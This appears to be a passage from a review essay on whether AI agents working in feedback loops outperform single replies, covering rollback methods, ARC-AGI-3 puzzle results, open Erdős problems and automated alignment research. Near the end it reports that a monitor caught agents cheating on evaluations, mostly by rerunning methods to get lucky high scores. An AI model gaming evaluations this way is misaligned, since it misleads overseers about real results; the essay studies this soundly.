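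The software saves the state of the environment before every action. A reviewer, which is the same model with a different prompt, examines the run when the agent asks for help, or at intervals that shorten when the run looks doubtful. If the reviewer decides that the run has gone wrong, the model picks the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, and the software restores that state and the conversation up to that point. The software also keeps a separate memory of facts about the environment, earlier progress and the reason for the failure. This memory leaves out claims about the current situation, such as what the agent is carrying, because the rollback may have made them false.

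Yu and colleagues compared the method, which combines reflection and rollback, with a plain ReAct agent on household tasks, science experiments and general questions. DeepSeek-V3's average success rate was 62.9% with ReAct and 69.4% with the full method. They also tested the parts separately on the science tasks, where the model scored 67.9% with ReAct, 70.5% with reflection alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The full method averaged fewer than one rollback per task.

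Because the weights stayed the same, training can't have improved the agent's first attempts. The gain must come from the reviews, the notes or the new attempts after a rollback. This supports the view that some failures to revise come from the agent's circumstances, including a contaminated transcript and an environment it can't reset. But the main text doesn't report how often a rollback turned a failing run into a successful one.

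The size of the effect is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a total of 271 science tasks, so the full method solved 17 more than reflection alone. With reviews at fixed rather than adaptive intervals, the same system scored only 69.0%. Either the timing of reviews matters a great deal, or chance accounts for part of the difference.

### New tasks and larger models

Most of the trained skills carried over to related tasks. SCoRe trained on one set of short programming problems and improved on another. ReflectPO trained in separate simulated environments and raised the average score on both test benchmarks, but not in every area. On telecom tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 14.4 to 26.3, while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed at about 25. LoongReflect trained on two of its seven question sets and also beat AgenticRAG-R1 on the other five. Its advantage shrank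 to 1 to 2 points on mathematics without a search tool.

It is less clear whether the training helps larger models. ReflectPO gained 5.8 points with 8 billion parameters and 3.4 with 4 billion, but two sizes don't establish a trend. Su and colleagues trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and warn that much larger ones may behave differently. The evidence for rollback covers a wider range of models. It prevented about 13% of ReAct's failures with Qwen3-14B, 18% with DeepSeek-V3 and 16% with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, so its benefit didn't disappear as the models improved. On general questions, however, the newest model did slightly better with Reflexion than with rollback.

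This training would be harder to extend to the long research projects that experts reviewed. SCoRe trained with only one round of revision, and ReflectPO limited each training run to about 24,600 tokens of output. Every method here also needed an automatic way to tell whether a run had succeeded, and nobody has one for judging the choice of a research plan.

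## Performance on tasks that one answer rarely solves

Some tasks can be checked automatically but are nearly impossible to finish in one reply, because the necessary facts appear only after the agent acts or because almost every first idea fails. An agent that always returned to its single-turn answer would fail these tasks, so the 2026 results on puzzle games, open mathematical problems and AI safety training are the strongest evidence against the sceptic.

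### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The games contain no words or familiar symbols. Random play should almost never win except on the easy opening levels.

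In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. The player has to recreate a target shown in the top-left corner by rotating the container correctly and then dipping it. An agent that replied only once, based on the opening screen, would have to guess what the keys do, what counts as winning and what the later levels look like.

The score depends on how quickly an agent learns. If a person meeting the game for the first time completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the level score is

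(h/a)², with the ratio h/a capped at 1.15.

Here h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and the software stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an agent never corrected itself. An agent that eventually worked out every rule but took four times as many actions as a person would score about 6%.

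When the foundation says humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

### Wrong rules that survived

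ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains some of these early failures. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The team wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by the sixth that another handled the paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for familiar games involving falling sand or spreading colours.

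The game ka59 shows how a success can reinforce a mistake. It has two target outlines and two characters, which the player can switch between. Opus wrongly thought that clicking teleported the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough for Opus to finish it in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. The signal that Opus had completed the first level was accurate, but Opus couldn't tell from it whether its rule was right, because the right rule and the wrong one both led to a win.

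Opus also strayed from correct ideas. On ar25 it recognised almost at once that movements were mirrored and much later discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then it began inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but kept considering other games instead of acting on it.

These cases fit the weak form of the sceptic's claim, because the models had useful evidence and often didn't act on it. However, ARC Prize gives examples rather than rates. GPT-5.5's scored runs also didn't return any reasoning, so its reasoning comes from a special mode that asked for more explanation.

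### From 0.50% to 62.7%

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a scaffold that gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness in July.

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. The table lists the score and approximate cost of some of the runs.

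| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Both columns describe the same model in the same month, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. Only the Standard score is comparable with the 0.50% from March. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

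The difference between the columns is still relevant to whether loops help. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves too, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness was therefore closer to a series of single-turn replies about a growing record, while OpenAI's version was closer to one continuous investigation. Both models scored higher at lower cost with OpenAI's version, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

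This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that clearing an agent's chat history helped. But their agents kept their files, including the best programs so far, whereas a player who forgets what a key does has to spend more moves finding out.

Astra's score is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which also rules out blind trial and error inside the games. It's less clear how often Astra corrected a wrong belief, because ARC Prize describes Astra's notes and tools but doesn't count the rules Astra replaced. Astra may often have explored before settling on a rule and got it right the first time.

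The closest thing to visible revision comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game called tu93, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added rules for fighting guards, modelled the guards that moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Astra extended its theory here as new facts appeared, and there is no sign that it had to withdraw a false one.

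### Open problems in mathematics

In a game, an agent can collect the missing facts by acting, but an open mathematical problem may require only an argument that nobody has found, rather than new facts.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 such conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose them for their interest and difficulty. None had a known solution in August 2026, so the models couldn't have memorised one. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. While working, it could run Lean any number of times, use other mathematical software, and search an offline library of papers.

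In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software let Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded a disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405.

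They made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup. These attempts don't count towards the benchmark score but show how much the results varied.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

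Separate Astra runs had to reach the same verdict, since Lean shouldn't accept both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, but they often used different methods. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

There was no single-reply baseline here either. A model that reasons at length might occasionally write a complete proof in one reply, but that seems unlikely for these problems, since the run lasted 15 hours with constant access to a proof checker. Measuring how much correction took place would also require logs of abandoned approaches.

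Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". They have since become more common. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions are harder to interpret than the official run's results because they were not produced under its fixed budget.

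### Automated alignment researchers

Most research lacks a check as definite as Lean's and must rely on noisy measurements that cover only part of what matters. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents working under those conditions.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly dropped. The agents could see each other's results but never the test questions. An agent started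 each new proposal in a fresh session, with a file recording what it had already tried.

Scores rose on all ten problems. The best method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about, and the improvements carried over to larger models.

The methods changed less than the scores. For flattery, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following an approach from the literature. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But on two problems, disguised harmful requests and hidden uncertainty, the agents switched about halfway through from training the model to imitate good answers to preference optimisation, once it scored better. The agents in the shadow evaluations never abandoned a method because of evidence after the first day.

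The agents also made their methods more complicated over the course of a run. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, more complicated ones had little or no advantage. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run, so much of the later work was refinement.

The capability check was also fairly coarse. Chen and colleagues calculate that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it mainly ruled out very large drops. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

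For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%.

The experiment in effect compared people's first proposals with the best result of a long machine search, so these figures don't show that the agents were better researchers. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per problem. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score, but a second attempt might have fixed some of those failures. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the experiment as a direct comparison.

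Another 60 runs were a better test of how much the first idea matters. In half of them, the agents had to implement a human's idea first but could later drop it, and in the other half they started from their own. Both groups reached similar scores, so the starting idea didn't determine how good the final result was, though the methods may have been quite different.

### Propose, test, keep or discard

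In each of these projects, the model proposes something, a test returns a result that the model can't change by arguing, and the agent keeps or discards the proposal. The model doesn't have to notice its own mistakes by rereading.

If the right answer makes up only 1% of a model's answer distribution, a majority vote will almost never return it. But 300 independent proposals will include it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a test that accepts only the right answer can then identify it. For the same reason, a reliable check could find B in the first section's example, where voting chose A.

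The rarer the right answer, the more accurate the test has to be. Suppose 1% of proposed answers are right and the test accepts all of them. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, only about half of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts only 0.1% of the wrong ones, 91% are right. Lean accepts practically no false proofs, but completing a game level is a weaker test of an agent's theory, as ka59 showed.

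Testing parts separately helps even more. If a solution has five parts and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries. An agent that can test each part and keep the ones that work needs about ten tries per part, or 50 in total. With the same effort, it could make ten complete attempts, which together have about a one in 10,000 chance of success.

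Many agent tasks can be solved in parts. In Lean, an agent can prove a small supporting result and build on it, and in ARC-AGI-3 it can learn what one key does before tackling the rest. But this only works if the parts stay useful, because an agent will later have to give up even a correct step if it was part of the wrong plan.

In this calculation the model never improves, because every proposal has the same chance of success. All the correction comes from the outside test, much as it came from the sign-up count for Park and Choi's agent. An agent can also use a failed test to decide what to try next, which makes its later proposals better. Only this second effect requires the agent to learn from its mistakes, and a final score doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

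### Other explanations for the success

Better base models explain much of the progress over time. On the Erdős problems, all five models ran in the same scaffold. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models solved neither, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose with newer models, which used a common interface. Developers may have trained these models on similar games, though the ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit this risk by making the private games unlike the public ones.

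That suggests many weaker models can't use a loop to improve on their first answer, but it doesn't make the strong claim true, because that claim compares an agent with the same model's single reply. If a stronger model can use a loop to improve on its first answer, the loop doesn't limit it to that answer.

The scaffold's contribution varies widely. On one version of an ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had designed around three of the public games. Some of the insight behind a result like that comes from the people who built the scaffold. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the same scaffold. The scaffold seems to matter less on the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in OEIS Open, a similar benchmark, adding subagents and a library of papers to a basic agent made no difference to accuracy.

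In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, Rodionov (2026) describes his previous agent, which wrote the game's rules as a program, simplified that program regularly and checked it by replaying past moves. Because the agent did all three, he couldn't tell which was responsible for its success. He therefore built four agents that add these parts in stages.

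The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that the gains came from many independent attempts. The agents of Chen and colleagues reported the best of about 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the highest score would on average be more than 2.5 standard errors above their true level. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The gains on the hidden benchmarks show that the improvement wasn't all noise, but a fair control would be 150 ideas proposed without seeing any results.

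Chen and colleagues came close to that control in one experiment by preventing the agents working on flattery from reading each other's results. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when sharing was allowed. This suggests that they benefited from feedback as well as from making more attempts. But each condition was run only once, and every agent could still see its own earlier scores.

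*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an agent for safety training beat methods that didn't adapt to earlier results. Such a comparison is evidence that feedback helped, rather than extra attempts, only if the agent and the other methods got the same number of attempts.

Two studies described earlier did match effort more closely, and their results differ. Yen and colleagues found that revision after feedback clearly beat independent sampling, but Cai and colleagues' programming agents did slightly better with four short runs than with one long one. Both kinds of run had access to test results, so the long run's only advantage was its history, which didn't help until the researchers branched the run and cleared the chat.

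The Erdős results are consistent with either pattern. Repeated attempts alone did not solve 56 of the unsolved problems, on which Astra failed 172 times in total. Longer attempts may have helped on others, since every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, and a run with the official budget would have stopped before reaching it. It is unknown whether two or three fresh $300 runs would have found a cheaper solution. Adamczewski and Bloom propose measuring this by varying the budget per attempt and the number of attempts separately.
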